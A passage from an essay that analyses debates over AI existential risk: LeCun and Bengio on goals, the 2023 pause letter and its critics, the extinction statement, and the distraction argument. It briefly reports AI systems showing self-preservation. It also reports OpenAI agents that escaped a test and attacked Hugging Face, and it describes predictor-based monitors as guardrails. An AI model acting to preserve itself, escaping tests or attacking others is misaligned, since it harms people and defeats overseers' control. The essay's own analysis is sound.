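The incident is much weaker evidence about the crux. The agents were not superintelligent, and OpenAI could still stop them and change how it trained and tested its systems. LeCun can therefore argue that this was the sort of accident he predicted in 2019, like an early jetliner losing a wing. Russell's side can argue that the makers found the flaw only after the machines had attacked someone. Neither argument settles whether people could correct a much more capable system.

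In an interview with the World Economic Forum, Bengio said that researchers were starting to see self-preservation in AI systems. He suggested that one reason might be pre-training, in which a language model learns from a vast amount of mostly human text. If so, a model may pick up self-preservation by imitating people who evolved it, rather than through natural selection or a calculation like the coffee robot's. That would be a problem for LeCun and Zador's original argument, because a system could acquire something like a survival instinct without evolving one. It would also be only weak support for Russell, whose argument was about what a machine works out for itself.

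### LeCun and Bengio on goals, 2026

Bengio acted as a mediator in the 2019 thread. He told LeCun that they were both trying to distance the subject from "terminator scenarios", and told another commenter that superintelligent machines were "not for tomorrow". By 2026 he had instead become one of the best-known people warning about the risk, and had founded LawZero to work on safer designs. In January 2026 he told Goldman that his recent research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (*AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, 2026).

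Bengio planned to separate understanding from agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he said he was more convinced than ever that people could build trustworthy machines that understand the world very well. He argued that predictors with goals of their own make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. That conclusion depends on training not favouring such predictors, just as Turner's calculation depends on how people choose objectives.

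In February 2026, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, LeCun returned to the subject on Facebook. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, reproduces his comments. LeCun said that Bengio wanted AI to make predictions without any goal, modelled on an idealised human scientist, because goals would give it drives and desires. He completely disagreed, writing that no system can do anything useful without an objective.

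They did agree that large language models are unsafe, but LeCun thought this was "precisely because they don't have any objectives" and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended machines that could do nothing except fulfil the goals people gave them, within safety guardrails they had to obey "by construction". He had presented this approach at Harvard two years before. In his slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he promised systems with common sense that could reason and plan while remaining "steerable and safe".

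His account of language models is hard to reconcile with the 2019 article, in which he treated machines' lack of an evolutionary history as reassuring. If language models are unsafe because they imitate people, then a machine can take on dangerous human behaviour without going through natural selection.

LeCun's paraphrase of Bengio was close to what Bengio had been saying, but the two men used "objective" differently. A weather model is trained with the objective of making its errors small, and its forecasts are useful even though it has no goal of changing the weather. LeCun's claim that everything useful has an objective is plausible if he meant a training objective, which Bengio's predictor would also have. Bengio was worried about the other kind of objective, a goal of bringing something about in the world.

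The paraphrase also left out how Bengio meant people to use his predictor, and he was partly to blame. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the way he had been communicating the idea "could have been better". He had talked a great deal about predictors without goals while companies were building agents with goals. In the short term, he wanted to use the predictor to monitor those agents. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action would cause various kinds of harm, and a guardrail could block the action if the estimate was too high.

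Bengio's predictor could therefore be part of LeCun's machine, which needs guardrails that detect dangerous actions before the machine takes them. Their complaints about present systems are also more alike than LeCun's post suggests. The World Economic Forum (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that "AIs have goals that we did not put in", and LeCun wants machines that have only the goals people give them.

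They still disagree about whether it is safe to build a powerful machine around a goal at all. LeCun's design would avoid Turner's criticism, because the objective would be explicit and the machine would actually pursue it. The coffee calculation would fully apply to it for the same reason, and its designers would have to include every penalty that mattered or be able to add the missing ones later. Bengio's monitor would need to predict harm from actions unlike any it had encountered before, and someone would still have to decide what counts as harm.

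## The letter asking for a six-month pause, March 2023

In late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Russell and Bengio signed the letter, and LeCun spoke against it. This time the argument was about a policy as well as a danger, and many people objected to things that were not in the letter.

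### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If they did not agree to one quickly, it wanted governments to impose it. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The institute said it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

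It gave most of its reasons as four questions:

| Question in the letter | Subject | What a pause in training could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" | False information, now and later | Delay more persuasive systems, but leave the existing ones in use |
| "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" | Lost work, mostly later | Give workers and governments a little more time |
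| "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" | Whether to build superintelligence at all | Postpone the decision |
| "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" | Existential risk | Give researchers time to work on safety |

Each question suggests a separate reason for the pause, so someone who dismisses the last as science fiction can still sign because of the first. But the pause is a poor remedy for present harms, since it would not have removed any products from the market.

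Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies. By 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatories, among them Tegmark, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Some early signatures were fake. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the list included the names of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

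### Present harms

The letter begins with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A note lists twelve works as evidence. The first is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google. (She is not Melanie Mitchell, Russell's opponent in the 2021 podcast.)

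The cited paper supports the letter's claim about serious risks, but not the part about "human-competitive intelligence". The risks it describes come from systems that produce fluent text without understanding it. Its authors also warned against language that makes such systems sound like thinking beings. The institute could fairly have cited the paper on the risks of language models, but this citation associated its authors with a premise they reject.

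The four replied on 31 March in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), Gebru's institute. They wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms from these systems" and listed three. The first was the exploitation of workers and the theft of data, and the letter contains nothing about either. The second was the spread of synthetic media, which the letter does address in its first question and its request for watermarks. The third was the concentration of power in a few hands. The letter has little on that, though it states that "unelected tech leaders" must not make the decisions about AI development.

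Gebru and her co-authors themselves quoted the letter's watermarking proposal and its line about tech leaders, and agreed with both, so they were wrong to write that it addressed "none" of the ongoing harms. They could have argued, correctly, that the institute mentioned these harms briefly and that its main request, the pause, would do nothing about them.

They also accused the institute of treating the future as a fixed path on which "our only choice is how fast to run". This had some basis, because the institute had written of disruptions "that AI will cause". But it had also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds at all, and had given examples of technologies that societies had stopped. One example was eugenics, which the letter lists among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects on society". The four authors objected that the harm from eugenics was real, not just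 potential, and they had read the letter accurately on this point.

Part of their statement was about the motives behind the letter, which they traced to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and to dreams of enhanced posthumans in space. Neither appears in the letter, and the institute's philosophy does not show whether its warnings are true. They also made a substantive argument, that talk of "digital minds" shifts responsibility from companies to their products. The letter's wording supports this, because the institute asked whether to let "machines" spread propaganda, although people would have to build and run them.

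In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went through the letter's questions in order. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were among the main risks of AI, but thought the institute had chosen a speculative version of each. They took the first question to be about malicious people automating propaganda, and answered that disinformation is harder to spread than to produce. They wrote that the real danger was people trusting false output. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

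But the institute had not mentioned malicious people, and its question referred to "propaganda and untruth". A wrong figure in a financial article is an untruth, so the question already covered what Narayanan and Kapoor offered as a correction.

Narayanan and Kapoor treated the question about jobs as a prediction that language models would make all jobs obsolete, but the institute had asked whether people *should* automate them. Still, the question only matters if automating all jobs is possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave a reason to doubt that. They argued that GPT-4's results in human exams show little about how useful it is at work. They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats the sellers' exaggerations, and noted that it relied on OpenAI's own report for the claim that AI was becoming human-competitive.

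Sarah Myers West made a similar complaint. The AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* reports that she thought the letter missed some major concerns, including the risk that AI could put many creative workers out of work. But the letter's phrase "the fulfilling ones" seems to include their jobs.

The Future of Life Institute responded to the general complaint on the same day as the DAIR statement. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning". This is good evidence of what the institute believed, but it doesn't show that the critics had misread the letter, which does not mention discrimination.

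### What the pause would have stopped

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun discussed the letter online on 7 April and took live questions from the audience, but nobody was there to defend the letter. DeepLearning.AI, the teaching company Ng founded, advertised the event as *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023).

LeCun said a delay in research and development struck him as "a new wave of obscurantism". According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, he said real harm was a reason to stop a product but not to "ban all of AI research". The Future of Life Institute had not asked for such a ban. Russell complained about the same misreading in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*.

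LeCun then weakened his own objection by saying that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, and that whether to stop product development was "a question". If he was right about GPT-4, the laboratory that the letter most obviously concerned was doing work he was willing to see governments regulate.

Ng first summarized the request accurately but later called it "a blanket pause". He suggested more constructive proposals, including safety research, auditing and public funding, all of which are in the letter. His practical objection was better. He thought competing companies and countries would not slow down, and that a government moratorium would be "terrible innovation policy". The institute had asked for a moratorium if the companies did not act, so his criticism of a moratorium addressed its actual proposal. In its FAQs, the institute guessed that the companies would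 privately like a pause and that a joint commitment would relieve the pressure on them.

Margaret Mitchell raised a more basic problem when she told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She was right. The institute later suggested measuring power by the computation used in training but gave no threshold, so a laboratory that wanted to comply could not have known exactly which training runs to stop.

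Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could contain the technology. They wrote that the letter compared AI to nuclear weapons and human cloning, although it mentions only cloning. They argued that language models were far cheaper to build than either, and that a model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. The institute wanted to pause only the training of models stronger than GPT-4. It thought very few organisations could train these, and this might well have stayed true for six months. The objection is much stronger against a long pause, because falling costs would keep increasing the number of people the pause had to stop.

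### Loss of control

Ng rejected a comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which biologists agreed on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. He said that a virus can escape from a laboratory, but he saw no realistic risk of "AI escape". The institute had made the comparison in its FAQs, so Ng was answering an argument that the letter's supporters used. The letter itself mentions the Asilomar AI Principles, which came from a much later meeting at the same place, but not the 1975 conference.

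Ng used "escape" to mean an AI outwitting billions of people who did not want it to harm them, which he thought implausible for decades or even centuries. He added that governments can make companies shut down their servers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 escaped from a test, but people could still stop them, so they did not escape in Ng's sense.

Ng also described the distant worry as one about "evil sentient killer robots", but the letter's argument does not depend on AI being evil or sentient. The institute had written in 2022 that the danger comes "not from AI's potential malevolence or consciousness, but from its competence". *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the people who signed the letter, quotes this line.

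As in 2019, LeCun thought the discussion was premature, this time comparing it to designing seat belts for a car that does not exist. His objection was about timing, and he was not denying that the institute's third question would eventually matter, since he expected AI to match human intelligence within the next few decades.

When someone asked why Bengio had signed, LeCun mentioned Bengio's politics and his distrust of companies that control technology for profit, but not the danger. Those may have been part of Bengio's reason, but the FAQs name him as one of the experts the institute consulted while writing the letter, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) repeats the letter's warnings about threats to humanity and a race that nobody controls.

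Narayanan sounded more dismissive than he was. Techdirt reports that he called the questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control "nonsense" and "ridiculous", but it also quotes a tweet in which he described them as "valid long-term concerns". He objected that people had used these concerns to divert attention from present harms, an argument that came up again with the extinction statement in May.

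Yudkowsky (2023) refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed. Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, did sign.

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the phrase "human-competitive", because he thought the key issue was what happens once AI becomes smarter than people. The letter uses the phrase twice, but one of its four questions is about minds that might "outsmart" us. The institute had therefore raised his concern, though as a question, while he was certain enough to write that everyone would die.

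Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and thought governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states should enforce an international agreement, much as they might enforce one on weapons, but this was easy to misread as a call to start bombing. A commenter on his repost of the article sympathised with him but pointed out that enforcement by airstrike is still violence, even when legal.

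Another commenter explained why someone much less certain than Yudkowsky might also want to stop. Suppose that a flight is worth 10 to a passenger and that dying in a crash is worth −1,000. If x is the chance of surviving, the flight is worthwhile only when:

10x − 1,000(1 − x) > 0

This gives x > 0.990, so the passenger should stay home if the chance of a crash is above about 1%. With the same numbers, someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone should oppose building it. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows why people who disagree enormously about the odds can support the same policy.

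A six-month pause helps only if people use the time to reduce the danger, so the calculation does not justify one. On the same scale, lowering the risk from 2% to 1.9% is worth about 1, so a pause that achieved this would be worthwhile only if the delay gave up less than a tenth of the flight's benefit. Hardly anyone who argued about the letter tried to estimate how much safer AI would be after six months.

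### Why people signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, including the first hundred who had public addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. Thirty-seven contributed, and the students spoke with 21 of them. Their paper was coursework and was not peer reviewed, but the interviewees read and approved what it said about them.

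Almost none of them had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and one had not read the whole letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed expected a pause. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request and gave the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist whom the institute lists among its most prominent signatories, "disagreed with almost every line".

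They signed anyway because they thought the letter would be useful. Some hoped it would give companies an excuse to be careful, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. James Koppel, a software researcher, did worry most about extinction, and thought even a 1% chance was too high.

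The interviewees mostly feared more immediate harms, such as convincing phishing emails, cloned voices in fake kidnappings, chatbots that people become attached to, and companies more powerful than small countries. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics who had signed the letter, was angry that content moderators in Kenya were badly paid and had no psychological support. This was also one of the main grievances of the letter's critics. Gebru and her co-authors had put worker exploitation first on their list of harms that the letter ignored.

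The sample is small, and about three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute. The interviews also took place after weeks of public criticism, when some signatories may have wanted to distance themselves from the letter. Struckman and Kupiec therefore can't show how many of the 27,565 signatories disagreed with it. But a few cases as clear as Vardi's are enough to show that a signature is poor evidence of why someone signed.

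This is partly because every precise statement in a mass letter puts off some potential signers. A figure for the chance of extinction would have driven away Vardi, and a longer ban might have driven away Perilli, who did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Koppel thought the letter was meant to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground". The four questions suit that purpose because a person who answers "no" to just one of them has a reason to sign.

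The institute also wrote that developers should build powerful AI only once "we" are confident its effects will be good, without explaining whether "we" meant companies, regulators or the public. A blog post called *Don't be fooled. The call to pause AI research is purely symbolic* criticized the letter for saying what should happen without naming who should do it.

Critics had to fill these gaps before they could reply. Gebru and her co-authors assumed the letter was based on longtermism, while LeCun seems to have imagined a ban on research. The same vagueness helped supporters. When reporters noticed that some signatories had doubts, the institute answered that signatories did not have to agree with everything in the letter. It explained that its staff had written the letter in consultation with a few experts, and that the other signatories had seen it only when asked to sign. This was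 candid, but much of the letter's influence came from its long list of names, which readers naturally took as a list of people who agreed with it.

### After the six months

No pause took place. Laboratories kept training more powerful systems, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. The institute had already conceded in its FAQs that its proposals would take longer than six months, and hoped the letter would build the political will for them. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought companies had slowed down, but that nobody could know.

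The letter's critics held their position. Shortly after his conversation with LeCun, Ng wrote *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, in which he blamed "AI doomsayers" who "forecast unlikely scenarios" such as losing control of AI. Some people do forecast that, but the institute had only asked whether to risk it. At least one signatory came to prefer a shorter text. In a comment on *Statement on AI Extinction* that spring, the signatory still thought the pause letter had helped but expected a very simple statement to keep the discussion on topic.

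*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that Yudkowsky's institute would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. A commenter on the TIME article then recalled that Yudkowsky had once told people who put their hopes in policy to try banning gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, before they took on AI. Yudkowsky replied that he had been arguing against people who thought policy would solve the problem and "therefore no doom". The commenter checked the old thread and found that the man Yudkowsky had answered gave policy a better than 50% chance, so he had not ruled out doom. Yudkowsky said of policy that "There is just nothing else left", though he was still not very optimistic about it.

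In 2025, the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a call to prohibit superintelligence. It also took up harms much closer to those its critics said it had ignored. In March 2026, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from AI companion apps, including through a form for reporting harm.

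## The one-sentence statement on extinction, May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Critics of the pause letter had a longer text to misread, whereas people argued mostly about what the 22-word statement left out.

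### Why one sentence

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. He said that human extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The Center gave a similar reason in its introduction, saying it wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. A researcher who worries privately may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would laugh at her, and a public list of names can show her that many of them wouldn't.

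Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 people had signed by the day of release. They included Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, as well as Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun had not signed. The Center for AI Safety's later list also includes Russell, Tegmark, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and a former prime minister of Nepal. The pause letter had included some fake names, but this time the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

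Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the dangers and the remedies. He thought a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. Columbia Journalism Review (2023) also attributed the statement's brevity to disagreement among the signatories.

The statement's short, general wording attracted two people who had disliked the pause letter. Moshe Vardi had signed the letter despite disagreeing with almost every line, and he also signed the one-sentence statement. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the letter because its proposals didn't go far enough, but he signed the statement, which contained no specific proposals.

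### What the sentence leaves out

The sentence gives no probability. Yudkowsky was close to certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, while Neel Nanda, another signatory, put the risk at 10% or more when Palisade interviewed him in 2026. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, signed and then wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had understood the statement to mean that AI was a risk like pandemics and nuclear war, which people should take seriously without panicking. His reading doesn't account for the word "extinction", but it is partly understandable because most people who worry about pandemics and nuclear war don't expect either to kill everyone.

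The word "alongside" is also loose, because it puts extinction from AI on a list of priorities without ranking them or claiming that they are equally likely. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths has the same expected death toll as a 10% chance of a war that kills 800 million, so someone could give the two equal priority while thinking the war ten times more likely. The Center for AI Safety was less careful in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which described a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Journalists who read the headline first could easily have thought that the signatories had compared the sizes of the two risks.

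The sentence contains no date either. In the press release, the Center referred to "advanced, future AI systems", which seems to exclude little beyond the chatbots of 2023.

The 22-word statement also does not specify how AI could cause extinction. It covers both an AI system that escapes human control and a person who uses AI to design a virus, either of which could cause extinction.

Finally, the sentence recommends no policy, though some signatories had policies in mind. Roose reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models. A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A critic could reasonably attack these ideas, but Yudkowsky and Schneier did not endorse them by signing.

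### Five replies

Of the five best-known replies, only one plainly denied that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) on the same day as the statement. They accepted that recent progress might have made it more likely that a future AI would "go rogue and wipe out humanity", but thought other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard works at the teaching and research group fast.ai, and Narayanan had already criticised the pause letter.

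They took "global priority" to mean a problem that is both very important and very urgent, then presented the signatories with a dilemma:

1. If existing AI systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once.
2. If the danger is further off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, society should give more weight to problems that are already here.

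This leaves out a third possibility, that the danger is fifteen years away and making AI safe would take twenty. In that case the work is already late, even though no existing system could hurt anyone. Hendrycks made a similar point in the press release when he said it was not too early to set up institutions. Their better argument was about how to prepare. They said that nobody can be confident of handling future risks without first doing the hard work on present ones, and that institutions built for today's AI would also help with tomorrow's. Someone could hold that view and still accept the statement.

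Lazar and his co-authors called "risk from AI" ambiguous but thought it implied an autonomous rogue agent. They objected that a "rogue human" could do the same damage much earlier with AI's help. If so, that is a reason to support the statement, since extinction would be just as complete. The statement's wording does not support their narrower reading, but the press release gives it some support. Hendrycks listed malicious use there among the immediate risks and separately warned that "future AIs" could threaten human existence.

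A notice from Lazar's own research group, MINT Lab, made the essay sound more sceptical than it was. *Response to Statement on Existential Risk* said the three men had argued that the risk comes from the people who control AI and not directly from AI. In the essay, they had written that the *greatest* risks have historically come from such people, and had left open the possibility of a rogue system. Both sides' publicity therefore overstated what the authors or signatories had claimed.

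The second apparent reply came in June, when the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) published a statement on AI harms and policy at its annual meeting in Chicago. It may not have been a reply to the extinction statement, which it neither mentions nor disputes. VentureBeat counted more than 150 signatories, including two former White House advisers, and mentioned the extinction statement as background. The FAccT statement lists biased algorithms that deny people healthcare among its examples of harm, and it calls on policymakers to use the tools that researchers already have. It does not mention extinction or deny the risk.

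At least ten people signed both the extinction statement and the FAccT statement, including Krueger, who started the extinction statement. His signature on both is strong evidence that they are compatible. Still, ten is a small share of the 250 or more people who eventually signed the FAccT statement. Gebru and Narayanan also signed it, and neither was persuaded that extinction should be a priority.

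Later in June, the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes its conclusion, in which the editors called existential risk narratives "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". If "actual" means "present", the editors were disputing priorities. If it means "real", they were denying that existential risk exists, which would need an argument about AI, not just a complaint about the conversation. Huw Price, who had signed the Center's statement, and Matthew Connelly described such critics as wanting to push the question aside or into the distant future, which covers both senses and doesn't settle which one the editors meant.

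The denial came from BCS, the British professional body for computing. It began inviting signatures on 7 June, and according to Fortune (2023) more than 1,370 people had signed when it published its letter on 18 July. The signatories begin by claiming that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity", and add in the same sentence that it will be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right".

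As BCS punctuated its letter, the "if" applies only to the good that AI will do. If it also applied to the threat, the letter would mean that AI is safe provided people make the right decisions, and many people worried about AI risk would happily sign that. The letter's signatories also wanted international collaboration and well-funded regulation, so they disagreed with the other side less about policy than about the danger.

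In the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, Rashik Parmar, the head of BCS, said that British technologists did not believe in the "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". The Center's signatories had not mentioned robots or evil. Ng was more careful in his letter to readers, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* He said he respected some of the scientists who had signed, and he asked for a conversation about "realistic risks".

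The last of the five was Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from October 2023. Its signatories borrowed the phrase "global priority" but applied it to openness, transparency and broad access. They accepted that people can abuse openly available models and that AI could cause "society-scale harm". They objected to the idea that "tight and proprietary control" was the only protection, and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer.

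The Center's statement contains no such idea, and licensing would not have to mean that only a few companies could build AI. Unless Mozilla's signatories had someone particular in mind, they were attacking an argument nobody had made. But they raised a real question about whether publishing AI models makes people safer. The answer depends on how AI would cause harm, which the 22-word statement doesn't specify. Publishing a model helps someone who wants to build a weapon with it, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. If the main danger is that a few companies gain permanent control over everyone else, publishing the model could make people safer.

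### The distraction argument

Many sceptics thought that publishing the extinction statement did harm, whether or not it was true, because it drew attention away from other problems. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute wrote in New Scientist that claims about existential risk were scary because they were redirecting the conversation about AI. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) made a similar objection to treating extinction as a global priority, and Melanie Mitchell used the argument on stage in Toronto that June. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) put it in practical terms, arguing that researchers have limited resources and so should deal with the more urgent harms first.

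Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Public attention, research money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Warnings about extinction use some of them up.
3. (Unstated) Without the warnings, much of this attention, money and time would go to the present harms of AI.
4. It would do more good there, because the harms are certain and people know ways to reduce them.
5. AI companies gain from talk about the far future, because it diverts scrutiny from the products they sell now. They can therefore be expected to keep encouraging it.
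6. So leading experts should not promote extinction as a global priority.

This is a serious argument, and showing that the risk of extinction is real would not refute it. Someone who puts that risk at 10% would probably reject premise 4, since even a small reduction in the risk could save more lives than completely removing a lesser harm. Premise 4 is much more plausible to people who think the risk is tiny or that nobody yet knows how to reduce it.

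The unstated premise of the distraction argument is that attention to extinction reduces the amount of attention given to present harms. Suppose that newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI, all on present harms. Then the extinction statement comes out, and they publish 200, half of them about extinction. Present harms now get half of the coverage instead of all of it, but there are still 100 articles about them. The University of Washington press office's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* described industry leaders and other prominent doomsayers as "monopolizing" the discussion, which is a complaint about the share of attention rather than the amount. Similarly, a donor who pays for research on extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention, in which case work on biased algorithms has lost no funding.

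The usual reply is that concern for one problem need not reduce concern for another. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that people could take the worst risks seriously and still talk about present harms. Alan Chan had also signed the FAccT statement. They were right, but critics can accept this and still say that, in practice, most people talk less about present harms when extinction is in the news. Newspapers have limited front-page space, even if researchers can sign statements on both issues within a fortnight.

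A stronger reply is that work on the two problems often overlaps. If governments require independent testing of AI systems, the testers can look for both racial bias and dangerous abilities. A liability law could also cover both kinds of harm. Lazar and his co-authors relied on this overlap when they argued that institutions for present risks would help with new ones. If they were right, fear of extinction could also bring money and political support to the institutions they wanted.

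Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the convenient results.

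The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risk. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which is that frightening stories about the future distract people from present problems.

Critics worried about scarce resources could accept all of it, though. A person who answers a survey can call every risk serious without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi would have tested the trade-off more directly if they had given each participant 100 points to divide between problems. Reading some headlines is also different from months of heavy coverage. Most importantly, the participants did not set the agenda of a parliament or the budget of a foundation. If a committee has time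 for ten hearings on AI and spends four on extinction, it has six left for everything else, however worried its members are about bias. To test whether extinction displaced other problems in this way, someone would have to compare hearings, grants and laws before and after May 2023, and check what else changed in those months.

### Regulatory capture and the motives of the signatories

On the day the statement was released, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. A company that says its product might one day end the world is also saying that the product is powerful. Other critics suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's.

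According to an article on The Conversation, competitors could copy ChatGPT because most of the research behind it was public, so established companies had reason to welcome rules that would keep competitors out. Even rules that look fair could do this. Suppose a licence costs every AI company $20 million a year in testing and paperwork. That is 1% of revenue for a company with sales of $2 billion, but all the revenue of a company with sales of $20 million.

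The motive is plausible, but it has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction. The charge also doesn't explain why hundreds of professors signed, including climate scientists and philosophers with no AI products to sell. Some companies also had reasons to play the risk down. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said in June 2023 that spending all our time on the extinction debate was "an absurd use of our time". He might well profit if customers stopped worrying about AI, but that doesn't show he was wrong.

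The Center's statement contains no argument to answer. Its force comes entirely from the names of the people who signed it. Their signatures serve as testimony, so it is fair to ask why they signed, even though this means discussing motive in place of argument.

A signature is evidence of what a person believes only to the extent that they would have been less likely to sign without believing it. With invented figures:

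| Signatory | Chance of signing if they think the risk is serious | Chance of signing if they don't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor with nothing to sell | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| An executive who would gain from signing | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |

A reader who starts out thinking it equally likely that each person does or doesn't believe in the risk should end up about 91% confident in the professor's sincerity and 56% confident in the executive's. Knowing about the executive's motive makes the signature nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't turn the signature into evidence that the risk is small. The professor's signature keeps its value. Even a sincere professor could be wrong about AI, and to find that out a reader would need arguments like Carlsmith's, whose quality does not depend on who makes them. (Carlsmith signed too.)

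Motive also matters when a company proposes a policy. Altman's support for licences was a good reason to check who would pay for them, who would write the tests and whether small competitors could pass. Lazar and colleagues warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire to the public and also "be trusted as the firefighters". They were disputing who should control the response to the danger, and what the companies stand to gain matters a great deal to that question.

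## The Munk Debate in Toronto, June 2023

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, four scientists met in Toronto to debate the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark and Bengio spoke for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Roy Thomson Hall was sold out. Unlike the arguments over the open letters, the debate had an official winner, decided by audience votes before and after the speeches.

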